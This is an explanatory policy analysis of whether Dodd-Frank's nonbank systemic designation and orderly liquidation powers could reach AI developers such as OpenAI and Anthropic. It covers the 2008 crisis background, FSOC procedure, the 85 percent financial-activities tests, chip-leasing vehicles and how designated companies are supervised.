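# Dodd-Frank orderly liquidation and nonbank systemic designation as templates for AI developers

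## What Dodd-Frank created and why AI developers raise the question

The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The act gave federal authorities two powers over large financial firms that are not banks. Under Title I, a council of regulators can place such a firm under Federal Reserve supervision while the firm is still paying its debts. Under Title II, the authorities can keep a failing firm out of the bankruptcy courts and hand it to a receiver, an official body that takes control of the company, sells or closes its operations and pays its creditors what it can.

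In late 2025, people in Washington began to ask what the government would do if OpenAI ran out of money. Dodd-Frank's orderly liquidation and nonbank designation powers are a natural place to look for an answer for AI developers, meaning companies that train and sell access to the most capable AI models, because Congress wrote these powers for companies whose collapse could badly hurt others. Both powers deal with financial risk and failure, which is a separate problem from a solvent developer having dangerous models.

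### Lehman and AIG

In 2008, US law already allowed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, to take over a failed bank and resolve it quickly outside the Bankruptcy Code. That autumn the FDIC took over Washington Mutual, the country's third-largest mortgage lender, and sold it to JP Morgan. The FDIC's authority did not cover investment banks and insurance groups. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 report *Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis* explains that many of these firms, like banks, borrowed heavily for short periods and put the money into assets they could not sell quickly. Any doubt about such a firm gives each lender a reason to withdraw its money before the others do.

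When the investment bank Bear Stearns faced such a run in March 2008, the Federal Reserve lent $12.9 billion to keep it from failing over a weekend and then about $29 billion more so that JP Morgan would buy it. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, feared that a bankruptcy would lock up creditors' cash, potentially for years.

Six months later Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest investment bank, was in the same position, and this time regulators said they would commit no public money. Bank of America, one possible buyer, bought Merrill Lynch instead. British regulators would not let Barclays, another possible buyer, proceed without a shareholder vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that had lent to Lehman, could no longer value its shares at the $1 investors took for granted. A $300 billion run followed on other money market funds,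 which large and medium-sized companies relied on for short-term cash.

American International Group (AIG), the largest US insurer, came close to failing on the same day. One of its affiliates had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a bond defaults, on many mortgage bonds. A cut in AIG's credit rating required it to post collateral on those contracts, and it could not borrow the money. On September 16 the Fed offered AIG an $85 billion credit line in exchange for 79.9 percent of the company, under its emergency lending power in section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act.

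Within two days, officials had tried ordinary bankruptcy on one firm and a rescue on another, and few people wanted to repeat either. The law offered no middle option for a company that was not a bank. The Congressional Research Service notes that governments facing this choice have generally paid for the rescue. That arguably encourages large firms to take more risk and grow even larger.

### The two powers and who holds them

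Title I, the preventive half of Dodd-Frank's approach, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). FSOC can designate a nonbank financial company if the company's material financial distress, meaning imminent danger of insolvency or default, could threaten US financial stability. It can also designate a company if the nature, scale or interconnectedness of its activities could pose that threat. The Fed then applies stricter rules on capital, ready cash and risk management, and the company must write a resolution plan, or living will, for winding it down quickly.

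Title II's orderly liquidation authority makes the FDIC the receiver of a failing financial company, with powers close to those it has long used on banks.

Four bodies matter for an official who wants to use either power:

- FSOC has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert. It cannot impose rules on anyone. It designates companies and makes recommendations, and in fifteen years it has used its formal power to recommend reforms to an agency once, on money market funds in 2012. In fiscal 2024 it had the equivalent of 36 full-time staff.
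- The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises a company after designation. It keeps its emergency lending power, but Dodd-Frank narrowed that power so that the Fed can no longer use it to rescue a single firm, as it did with AIG.
- The FDIC acts as receiver under Title II, alongside its older work of insuring deposits and closing failed banks.
- The Treasury has the most say. Designation takes a two-thirds vote that must include the Secretary, which amounts to a veto. The Secretary also makes the final decision to use Title II, and the Treasury lends to the receiver through a credit line called the Orderly Liquidation Fund.

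Most of the details on FSOC come from the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), which reports that the council has designated only four companies (AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife) and that none has held that status since 2018.

Two of FSOC's statutory purposes bear on AI. The first is to identify risks to financial stability, including risks that arise "outside the financial services marketplace". That wording seems broad enough for FSOC to study an AI developer of any legal category, but FSOC can designate only financial companies. The second is to end shareholders' and creditors' expectation that the government will shield them from losses. OpenAI's critics accuse it of cultivating that expectation.

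### How a stand-alone AI developer pays its way

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two most prominent AI developers that are not part of a larger company, depend mainly on money from shareholders, whereas Lehman depended on lenders who could withdraw their funding overnight. The two developers' largest payment commitments are for computing they have not yet used.

Anthropic's position is better documented because it listed its shares in November 2026 and had to publish accounts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, fourteen times that of the same period in 2025. The accounts also show a loss of $80 billion, which is mostly not a cause for concern. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and as their value rose, accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss, though no cash left the company. Excluding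 that loss, staff share awards and a few other items, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11 percent. The listing raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026).

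Anthropic's weak point is its computing commitments. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion. Of that, 70 percent, or about $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. That is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts total computing commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion, perhaps because he includes more contracts. Anthropic held between $122 billion and $131 billion before the listing, depending on the estimate.

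OpenAI is private, and its figures reach the public through leaks. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion. Press reports put its operating loss for that quarter at either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion. The smaller figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

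Since then growth has stalled. OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its own expectations, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Annualized revenue extrapolates a short period to a full year, so it is less reliable than the quarterly figure. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has had trouble closing a $20 billion funding round. An unnamed source told Fortune that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last a little under three years at the present rate. OpenAI is therefore not in material financial distress on these figures, and Anthropic is further from it.

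OpenAI's commitments are larger than Anthropic's. In January 2026 they came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Warren (2026) lists $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle, plus at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia. She also estimates a gap of up to $300 billion between these commitments and OpenAI's revenue. The estimate is rough because she assumes OpenAI will meet its own optimistic sales targets from 2028 on, counts no revenue before then, and leaves out every cost except the commitments.

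Much of the borrowing that supports AI developers appears in other companies' accounts. OpenAI's partners, including Oracle and the data-center company CoreWeave, had borrowed almost $100 billion to build for it, according to figures Warren cites. In June 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from the trading platform Augment, described a similar arrangement, a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a separate company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. At that point, no one had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed. An official who looked only at a developer's own debts would miss most of the lenders who stand to lose money if the developer stops paying.

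The suppliers are often shareholders too. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI in January 2026, and Nvidia had promised to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages. Anthropic's funding round in the spring of 2026 included $15 billion from large cloud companies, $5 billion of that from Amazon, according to the announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. If the developer failed, such a supplier could lose both its investment and its biggest customer.

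By contrast, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, have income from other businesses, such as advertising or rocket launches. If their AI models lose money, the parent company can cover the loss or close the unit, and creditors face losses only if the whole group fails. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) cites the BBC's description of Anthropic as the first purely AI-focused company to offer shares publicly, although SpaceX had listed five months earlier. The two kinds of company are not fully separate, however, because SpaceX is one of the partners in Anthropic's computing contracts.

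### The "backstop" remark

On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in a Wall Street Journal interview that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would make it possible to finance data-center chips. She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

She withdrew the remark that night. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, published his own post the next day. CIOL (2025), a technology news site, quotes him as writing, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". But he favored government-owned computing capacity and acknowledged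 talks about loan guarantees for US chip factories.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and crypto, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, adding, "If one fails, others will take its place" (quoted in Quartz). Administration officials anonymously told Bloomberg that the idea was not on the table (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

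Warren was not satisfied, and on November 18 she wrote to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she asked whether anyone in the administration had prepared an explicit or implicit backstop for an AI company and when they would use it. She suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to pay. On January 28, 2026, she wrote to Altman, noting that Sacks had not yet answered, and asked for OpenAI's revenue projections, the terms of its partnerships and a record of its talks with the government about loan guarantees.

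Warren's evidence for a deliberate strategy is weak, consisting mostly of OpenAI's requests for tax credits, loans and loan guarantees, which many industries seek and which she herself calls important tools. Leicht's essay *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* makes a more modest claim, that OpenAI gains from merely seeming too big to fail because the impression reassures investors and makes it risky for politicians to withdraw their support. Leicht doubts that the government would bail OpenAI out, because the company employs few people compared with the carmakers rescued in 2008 and 2009, other firms could use its data centers, and AI is unpopular with voters. But he also doubts Sacks's argument about substitutes, because he finds it hard to see how OpenAI could collapse without hurting the partners and investor confidence that its rivals rely on.

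Sacks also did not say what officials would do instead of a bailout if an AI developer failed. Regulators refused public money for Lehman too, but the Fed lent to AIG the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy. A promise of no bailout is easier to believe when officials have another procedure ready, and Congress wrote Title II to provide one for financial firms.

The argument was still going in November 2026. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reported that when President Trump intervened to restore Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia, Senator Bernie Sanders said the owners of the big technology companies, not taxpayers, should pay if AI companies fail. That episode concerned who would run a chipmaker, not an AI developer that could not pay its debts.

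### The questions in order

An official with a failing or fragile AI developer to deal with would meet these questions roughly in this order:

1. Does the developer count as a financial company? Dodd-Frank sets the bar at 85 percent of revenue or, for designation, assets, while Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the industry code for software.
2. If it does count, what must FSOC show in order to designate it, and would the decision survive a lawsuit like the one MetLife won?
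3. Would the developer's failure in fact threaten financial stability, the subject of a Senate letter to FSOC in January 2026?
4. When failure is close, who has to agree before the FDIC can take over in place of Chapter 11, the ordinary bankruptcy procedure under which a company reorganizes while it keeps operating?
5. How would a receiver keep the models running for customers, and who would pay for it?
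6. If neither Dodd-Frank power applies, do financial regulators have other powers that reach a technology supplier?
7. If those fall short as well, what would Congress have to write into a new law, both for supervising a developer before it fails and for winding it down afterwards?

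## Checking whether the company counts as financial

Both Dodd-Frank powers apply only to financial companies, so an official who wants to use either on an AI developer must check the developer's accounts before asking how much harm its failure would do. No large AI developer comes close to the 85 percent threshold on revenue. A developer holding a great deal of unspent investor money might meet the threshold on assets, which count only for designation, though Congress probably did not intend that result.

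### The test in each title

Section 102 of the U.S. Congress's *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2025 text) sets the test for designation. A company is "predominantly engaged in financial activities" if at least 85 percent of its annual gross revenue comes from activities that are "financial in nature", or if at least 85 percent of its assets relate to such activities. Both figures are consolidated, so they cover the company and all of its subsidiaries.

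The act defines "financial in nature" by reference to section 4(k) of the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which lists the businesses that certain owners of banks may run. The FTC's *Activities That Are Financial in Nature* reproduces the opening items, which include lending money, selling insurance and giving investment advice. The full list is much longer and includes less obviously financial activities, such as printing checks and running a travel agency in connection with financial services.

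Section 201 sets the test for liquidation. It has no asset test, but it also counts activities that are "incidental" to financial ones. According to an FDIC staff memo (2013), regulators had identified only one such activity, acting as a "finder" who brings buyers and sellers together.

Title I, which covers designation, and Title II, which covers liquidation, each have their own detailed rule. The Federal Reserve wrote the designation rule, *Definitions Relating to Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act (Regulation PP)* (2013), and the FDIC wrote the liquidation rule, *Predominantly engaged in activities that are financial or incidental thereto* (12 CFR 380.8). Both are in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

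| | Designation (Title I) | Liquidation (Title II) |
|---|---|---|
| Section of the act | 102 | 201 |
| Detailed rule | Regulation PP (12 CFR part 242) | 12 CFR 380.8 |
| What must reach 85 percent | Revenue or assets | Revenue |
| Activities that count | Financial in nature | Financial in nature, plus finder services |
| Period | Either of the last two completed fiscal years, or all the facts at the time | The same |
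| Place of incorporation | US or foreign | US only |

The Federal Reserve explained its choices in *Definitions of "Predominantly Engaged In Financial Activities" and "Significant" Nonbank Financial Company* (2013). It chose a two-year window so that a brief swing in a company's accounts would not change its status. The "all the facts" option is for sudden changes, such as a merger halfway through the year. Several commenters wanted a threshold below 85 percent, but the Fed replied that it could not lower a number that Congress had set.

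Two categories of company are exempt from Title II's revenue test. The first is bank holding companies. An AI developer could in theory become one by buying a bank, but a bank holding company generally may not own more than 5 percent of the voting shares of a nonfinancial company, so the developer would have to give up its AI business. The second is companies that FSOC has already designated. A developer that FSOC designated based on its assets would therefore also be a financial company under Title II, even if it had no financial revenue.

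### Revenue from models

Call a company's financial revenue F and its other revenue N. The company passes if

F ≥ 0.85(F + N)

Subtracting 0.85F from both sides leaves 0.15F ≥ 0.85N, so F must be at least 5.67 times N. A developer therefore needs at least $5.67 from finance for every dollar it earns by selling access to its models.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026. If all of that came from its models, OpenAI would need about $283 billion a year in financial revenue to count as financial. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $67 billion, so it would need $381 billion. Google, Meta and SpaceX are even further from qualifying, because revenue from advertising and rocket launches also counts as nonfinancial.

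A developer might earn some financial revenue from purchases that people make inside a chatbot. Both rules cover transferring money, providing a device for transferring it, and arranging financial transactions for other people. A payment fee would therefore probably count under both titles. (FSOC also has a separate power to designate payment systems, under Title VIII.)

A commission for sending a buyer to a shop looks like a finder's fee, which counts as financial revenue only for liquidation. Under the FDIC's rule, the buyer and seller must negotiate and complete the sale themselves, and the finder may not own the goods, deliver them or bargain over a particular sale on someone's behalf. A chatbot that shows a list of shops with links would qualify as a finder. An AI agent that negotiates the price and places the order probably would not, although part of its fee might still count as payment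 for arranging a financial transaction.

The legal label makes little difference at this scale. If the developer kept 2 percent of each purchase, customers would have to spend about $14 trillion a year, close to half of US economic output, for it to earn $283 billion in fees.

Revenue from processing financial data might also count. Regulation PP covers the processing, storage and transmission of data that are "financial, banking or economic", which plausibly includes what a bank pays a developer for a model that reads loan files. The Federal Reserve made clear that other data processing does not count. "Economic" is a loose word, and a lawyer might argue that it covers invoices and sales forecasts. But people also use the same models for writing software, homework and companionship, and revenue from all those uses is unlikely to fit within the 15 percent that can be nonfinancial.

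Two other items on the list are broader than they sound. Financial advice includes tax preparation, general economic information and lessons in managing money, all of which people ask chatbots for. Management consulting counts even when the subject is not financial, if the consultant only gives advice and does not control the client. An official could argue that a business with a chatbot subscription is buying management advice. This argument seems weak for 85 percent of a developer's revenue, since much of what businesses buy is finished work, such as code, and a flat monthly fee covers recipes as well as tax questions.

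Investment income would not bring OpenAI up to the revenue threshold either. If it earned 4 percent a year on the $130 billion reportedly on its balance sheet, it would have $5.2 billion of financial revenue alongside $50 billion of other revenue, or about 9 percent of the total.

Section 4(k) lets the Fed, in consultation with the Treasury Secretary, add new activities to the list, and the Fed applies the 85 percent test to the list as it stands on the day of the decision. In principle the Fed could add the sale of access to AI models, and every specialist developer would then pass the test. That would be hard to defend, because when commenters complained in 2012 that the draft definitions might catch the ordinary business of manufacturers and retailers, the Fed narrowed several of them in the final rule. The addition would also have a large side effect. Some bank-owning groups could start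 selling AI models too, because the list sets out what they may do.

### Developers with a lot of unspent money

The asset test could turn out differently, because a developer's largest asset may be money that it has raised and not yet spent. How that money counts depends on where the developer keeps it. The main rules in Regulation PP and the Fed's explanation of it are:

- Cash drops out of the calculation. It counts neither as a financial asset nor as part of total assets.
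- Cash equivalents, which are very safe investments that come due within a few months, count as financial.
- Treasury securities and similar liquid investments also count as financial. Some commenters asked the Fed to leave them out, and it refused, on the grounds that buying investments that a bank may hold is part of banking. It also declined to exempt a company's internal management of its own money.
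- Stakes in other companies count as financial unless the investor consolidates those companies in its accounts or persuades FSOC otherwise. It could do so by showing, for example, that it bought into a supplier to secure its supplies.
- Unpaid customer bills count as loans unless the company shows that they are not really credit, for instance because it charges no interest.
- Goodwill, the premium a company pays over the fair value of what it acquires, drops out like cash.

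Under the third rule, even a young laboratory with no product can count as a nonbank financial company. Suppose it has $1 billion in a bank account, $8 billion in Treasury bills, and $1 billion of chips and office equipment. The bank account doesn't count, so $8 billion of the remaining $9 billion is financial. That is 89 percent, enough for the laboratory to qualify. If it sells $1 billion of Treasury bills to buy more chips, its share falls to 78 percent, but it would still qualify for a time because the rule accepts either of the last two year-ends.

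Venture investments also make a developer more likely to count as financial. A developer that buys small stakes in start-ups to sell at a profit adds to its financial assets, and it would struggle to rebut the presumption. Stakes it holds for strategic reasons, such as a share in a chip designer it buys from, are easier to exclude. Under the FDIC's rule for liquidation, the income from such stakes also counts as financial unless the agencies have information that makes this inappropriate.

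The largest developers may be close to counting as financial companies. Anthropic held at least $122 billion before its listing, which raised another $81 billion. If it kept the whole $203 billion in cash equivalents and securities, it would count as financial as long as its other assets came to less than about $36 billion. Chips it owns, leases that have already started and prepaid computing would all count toward that limit. Most of its commitments to buy computing later would not, because a promise to buy something is not yet an asset. On the same assumptions, OpenAI, with $130 billion, could hold about $23 billion of other assets and still count as financial.

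Given these sums, an official should check the balance sheet, including how much of the money is in plain bank deposits, before deciding that Title I is unavailable. The sums do not show that either company counts as financial.

Even for a company that passes, this test would be an uncomfortable basis for designation, because it becomes harder to meet as a developer runs out of money, which is when the official would most want the developer to pass. FSOC could deal with this by designating early, since a designation keeps the developer eligible for Title II until FSOC votes to rescind it. But FSOC has to reconsider every designation at least once a year, and a developer that had sold its securities to buy chips would have a good argument for release.

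The laboratory in the example could also easily avoid being classified as financial. If it moved $3 billion from Treasury bills into its bank account, that money would drop out of the calculation and the financial share would fall from 89 to 83 percent, without making the laboratory any less rich or risky. It would need to do this at two consecutive year-ends, and FSOC could still consider all the facts, but those facts would include the deposits.

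A court might also doubt that Congress meant to classify a software company as financial because it kept its investors' money in Treasury bills. The Fed defended its list partly by saying that the act was ambiguous and that the Fed was the right body to resolve the ambiguity. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright v. Raimondo, judges no longer defer to an agency just because a law is unclear. The Fed is still in a better position than many agencies, because Congress expressly told it to write the requirements for this test.

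Title II is less useful here because it has no asset test. A laboratory with no sales might meet the revenue test if its only income is interest. However, accountants often record interest as "other income" rather than revenue, which would leave no revenue to measure. A laboratory with no sales also has no customers who would lose a service if it closed.

### Companies that own the chips

Some companies that finance an AI developer's hardware are more likely to count as financial than the developer itself. Leasing is a financial activity under section 4(k) when the lease works like a loan. For equipment such as chips, the initial lease term must be at least 90 days and the lease must be "nonoperating". According to a footnote in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), this means the owner may not directly or indirectly operate, service, maintain or repair the equipment during the lease.

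Most cloud companies don't count as financial. Oracle and CoreWeave, for example, sell capacity on machines they run, so their revenue from AI developers is not financial revenue.

The deal planned for leasing $36 billion of chips to Anthropic, by contrast, involves a special-purpose company that only owns the chips. If that company has nothing except chips, a lease and some debt, and someone else looks after the chips, nearly all of its revenue and assets are financial. If it pays a contractor to replace broken chips, however, it is arguably servicing them "indirectly", which could change the result. It avoids this problem if Anthropic or the data-center operator pays the contractor instead, so the lawyers who draft the lease can determine whether the company counts as financial.

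Data-center buildings have to meet two further conditions because they are real property. The owner must expect to recover its full investment and financing costs from rent, tax benefits and the building's value at the end of the lease. That final value may not exceed 25 percent of what the building cost. For a $10 billion building, the final value could supply at most $2.5 billion, so rent and tax benefits would have to supply at least $7.5 billion plus financing costs. A long lease to a single developer might meet these conditions, but a short lease whose owner hopes to find another tenant afterwards would be ordinary property rental.

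The funds that lend to these special-purpose companies are easier to classify, because lending is the first item on the list. FSOC has also designated the financial part of a mostly nonfinancial business before, when it designated GE Capital, the finance arm of the industrial group General Electric. But an official would have to check where each special-purpose company is incorporated, because Title II does not apply to one incorporated in the Cayman Islands, for example.

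Suppose a developer stops paying rent on its leased chips, the leasing company cannot repay its lenders, and the FDIC becomes the leasing company's receiver. The FDIC would control the chips and the lease, so it could avoid a rushed sale, look for another tenant and divide the losses among the lenders in an orderly way. This could be useful if the main danger is that those lenders will fail too.

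Taking over a company that leases chips to the developer would do much less for people who use the developer's models. The developer would keep the models, the staff who run them and the contracts with customers, so the FDIC would not control any of these. The developer would probably be in Chapter 11, where it could ask the court to let it give up the lease. The FDIC might then be left with chips that no one is leasing. If the developer had leased from ten such companies, officials would also need to justify taking over each one separately.

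Designating a leasing company before anything went wrong would let the Fed limit the company's borrowing. That might make its lenders safer, but it would give the Fed no control over how much computing the developer promised to buy.

### The anti-evasion clause

Section 113(c) of the act covers companies that arrange their affairs to avoid designation. It has no 85 percent test, so at first sight it could reach an AI developer.

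To use its anti-evasion authority, FSOC needs the same two-thirds vote as for an ordinary designation. It must find that the company "is organized or operates in such a manner as to evade" Title I. It must also find that distress in the company's financial activities, or their size or interconnectedness, "would" threaten US financial stability. An ordinary designation requires only that the company "could" do so. FSOC then has to report its reasons to Congress.

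The evasion finding would be hard to make against most developers. OpenAI and Anthropic fall below the 85 percent revenue threshold because they sell software, which they would do whether or not Dodd-Frank existed. The Federal Reserve described the clause's target as companies that carry on financial activities but change how they do so to escape designation. A lender that bought supermarkets to dilute its financial revenue would be a clear example.

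Even if FSOC could show evasion, the Fed would supervise only the company's financial activities, because Congress expressly excluded the rest. The company could move its financial activities into a separate holding company, and the Fed could require it to do so. If a developer hid a large payments business behind its software revenue, the Fed could set capital rules for that business. It could not supervise the developer's models, data centers or computing contracts, where most of a developer's financial risk lies.

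The clause also does not help with the laboratory that moves its Treasury bills into a bank account. For the purposes of section 113(c), "financial activities" exclude a company's internal treasury and investment work, although the Fed counts that work toward the 85 percent test. Even if FSOC proved that the laboratory had moved the money to avoid designation, the Fed would have nothing to supervise.

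## Designating a nonbank company as systemically important

If an AI developer passed the 85 percent test, FSOC could consider designating it under section 113 of Dodd-Frank, which is worded broadly enough that a large developer could plausibly fit. But designation would achieve less than that wording suggests. Most of the Federal Reserve's rules for designated companies concern borrowing and lending, and another part of the act probably keeps the Fed from regulating a developer's main business. FSOC also has not designated any company since 2014.

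### What FSOC has to find

Under section 113, FSOC can designate a nonbank company based on either its distress or its activities. FSOC relied on the distress ground in all four of its designations. The activities ground covers the "nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness, or mix" of the company's activities, and FSOC could use it to designate a company in good financial health.

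The U.S. Congress also listed ten factors that FSOC must consider, plus any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate. Most of them suit a lender or an insurer better than an AI developer:

| Factor | How it applies to a stand-alone AI developer |
|---|---|
| Leverage (borrowing relative to the company's own capital) | Low so far, because shareholders supply most of the money |
| Off-balance-sheet exposures | Very large if computing contracts count; Anthropic's non-cancellable ones come to about $441 billion |
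| Dealings with large banks and other significant financial companies | Often indirect, through lenders to its suppliers |
| Importance as a source of credit and ready cash | Negligible |
| Importance as a source of credit for poor and underserved communities | Negligible |
| Assets it manages for other people | Negligible |
| Nature, size, concentration and interconnectedness of its activities | Large and growing |
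| Existing supervision by a financial regulator | Little or none |
| Amount and nature of its financial assets | Possibly more than $100 billion |
| Liabilities, including reliance on short-term funding | Little debt that lenders could withdraw overnight |

The act doesn't assign weights to the factors, so a company that makes no loans could still qualify. The case for designating an AI developer would have to rest mainly on its computing contracts and how many other companies depend on it.

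Before deciding whether to designate a company, FSOC can demand information from it through the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury unit that had the equivalent of 162 full-time staff in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. If FSOC still cannot tell whether the company's financial activities pose a threat, it can ask the Fed to examine the company for that purpose alone. Both powers cover only financial companies, so a developer that fails the 85 percent test could refuse to comply.

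### The vote and the timetable

The two-thirds majority for a designation is seven votes when all ten seats are filled and six when one is vacant, and one of those votes must be the Treasury Secretary's. The procedure runs as follows:

1. FSOC votes on a proposed designation and sends the company a written notice with its reasons.
2. The company has 30 days to request a hearing, and FSOC must schedule one within 30 days of the request. The company submits its case in writing unless FSOC agrees to hear it in person.
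3. FSOC has 60 days after the hearing to give the company its final decision, which takes another two-thirds vote.
4. The company has 30 days to sue in federal court, either where it has its head office or in Washington. The judge may ask only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the standard under which MetLife won.

The time from notice to final decision is therefore at most about 120 days, or 40 if the company does not ask for a hearing. FSOC's preliminary review takes additional time.

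In an emergency, FSOC can waive the notice and hearing by the same two-thirds vote, but it must tell the company within 24 hours. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing. FSOC has 15 days to schedule it and must issue a final decision within 30 days of the hearing.

An official could in principle use this waiver to designate a developer over a weekend. The developer would still have to be a financial company, and FSOC would have to show that the company could threaten financial stability. Supervision would come too late to do much good, since a designated company has up to 180 days to register with the Fed. In practice, an emergency designation would mainly make the developer eligible for Title II.

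Lifting a designation after an annual review also takes a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, so the Secretary can keep a designation in place even if every other member votes to lift it.

### What a designated company has to do

Sections 165 and 166 of the act set out most of the standards that the Fed applies to a designated company. They include:

- **Capital and leverage.** The company must fund a minimum share of its assets with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before creditors do.
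- **Liquidity.** It must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to meet its payments during a period of stress.
- **Stress tests.** The Fed estimates each year whether the company would have enough capital in a severe downturn, and the company runs tests of its own.
- **Resolution plan.** The company's living will has to work in ordinary bankruptcy. It describes the company's ownership, assets, debts and contracts, and names its major counterparties.
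- **Exposure limits and reports.** The company generally may not have credit exposure to any one other company of more than 25 percent of its own capital. It must also report what it and other large financial companies owe one another.
- **Early remediation.** As the company's finances weaken, the Fed first restricts dividends, acquisitions and growth, and later can require new capital, new managers or asset sales.

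The resolution plan requirement has the strongest enforcement. If the Fed and the FDIC jointly decide that a plan is not credible and the company fails to fix it, they can impose stricter capital rules or restrict the company's growth. After two more years, they can order it to sell assets or operations. But the plan does not bind a bankruptcy court or a receiver, so it is useful mainly as preparation.

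A designated company also pays assessments that, along with those on large bank holding companies, fund FSOC and the Office of Financial Research. Unlike a bank holding company, it doesn't have to give up its nonfinancial businesses.

These requirements can take years to arrive because the Fed tailors them to each company after designation. FSOC designated GE Capital in July 2013, and the Fed issued its final order on the company's standards in July 2015. The Fed proposed standards for designated insurers in 2016 but never completed them, so AIG spent four years and Prudential five under designation without capital rules written for them. The Fed also had not finished its early-remediation rules by the time the last company's designation ended.

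### Applying the standards to chips, contracts and models

Capital rules would have little effect on a developer that shareholders already fund. Its models barely appear on its balance sheet, because US accounting rules treat most research spending as an expense. Most of its future computing bills don't appear there as debts either. Section 165 tells the Fed to consider off-balance-sheet activities, but the act's examples are financial, such as guarantees and swaps.

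If the Fed stretched that language to cover computing contracts and required equity equal to 10 percent of their value, Anthropic would need about $44 billion for its $441 billion in contracts. Its November listing alone raised $81 billion, so the requirement would have to be much higher to change how much computing Anthropic could commit to buy.

A bank-style liquidity rule would also be easy to meet. The main rule for large banks requires enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of expected withdrawals and other payments under stress. OpenAI's commitments of $175 billion a year average about $14.6 billion a month. If the $130 billion reportedly on its balance sheet is all cash or easily sold assets, OpenAI could cover almost nine months of commitments with no revenue. A useful rule for a developer would cover a year or two, because the likely danger is a failed funding round,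 which would take much longer than a bank run to exhaust its cash.

The limit on exposure to a single company would be of little use for most AI developers, because it protects a lender from a borrower's failure and a developer is usually the one that owes money. It might matter if a developer had lent heavily to a supplier. The exposure reports would help more, but they cover only dealings with significant financial companies. They would miss, for example, Oracle's borrowing to build for OpenAI and the banks that lent Oracle the money.

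Stress tests could be valuable if the Fed replaced the usual scenarios of unemployment and falling house prices with ones in which a developer's sales stop growing while its computing bills rise, or a rival halves its prices. The Fed could then base early remediation on how many months of cash the developer has left, and restrict new computing contracts when that number falls too low. The act allows such forward-looking indicators, but the Fed would have to design them from scratch.

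The resolution plan would probably be the most useful requirement. An official would want to know which data centers hold copies of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which suppliers can cut off service after a missed payment, and which customers would need time to switch. Little of that appears in ordinary financial accounts. A developer could write such a plan without being subject to capital rules, and it would help a bankruptcy judge as much as a receiver.

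Section 167 is a more basic obstacle. It lets the Fed make a designated company put its financial activities in a separate holding company, and the Fed must do so if that is necessary to keep its supervision from extending to the company's commercial activities. Like the anti-evasion clause, the section does not cover internal treasury and investment work.

This could leave the Fed very little to supervise at a developer that counts as financial only because it holds Treasury bills. Selling access to models is commercial, and managing the bills is internal treasury work. The Fed might argue that the standards in section 165 apply to the designated company as a whole, but the developer would have a strong reply. Designation would still make it possible to use Title II, which may be the better reason to seek designation.

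### The four companies that FSOC designated

FSOC's record consists of three insurers and one finance company:

| Company | Designated | Approximate assets | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | $550 billion | FSOC vote, September 2017 |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | $540 billion | FSOC vote, June 2016 |
| Prudential | September 2013 | $700 billion | FSOC vote, October 2018 |
| MetLife | December 2014 | $900 billion | Court ruling, March 2016 |

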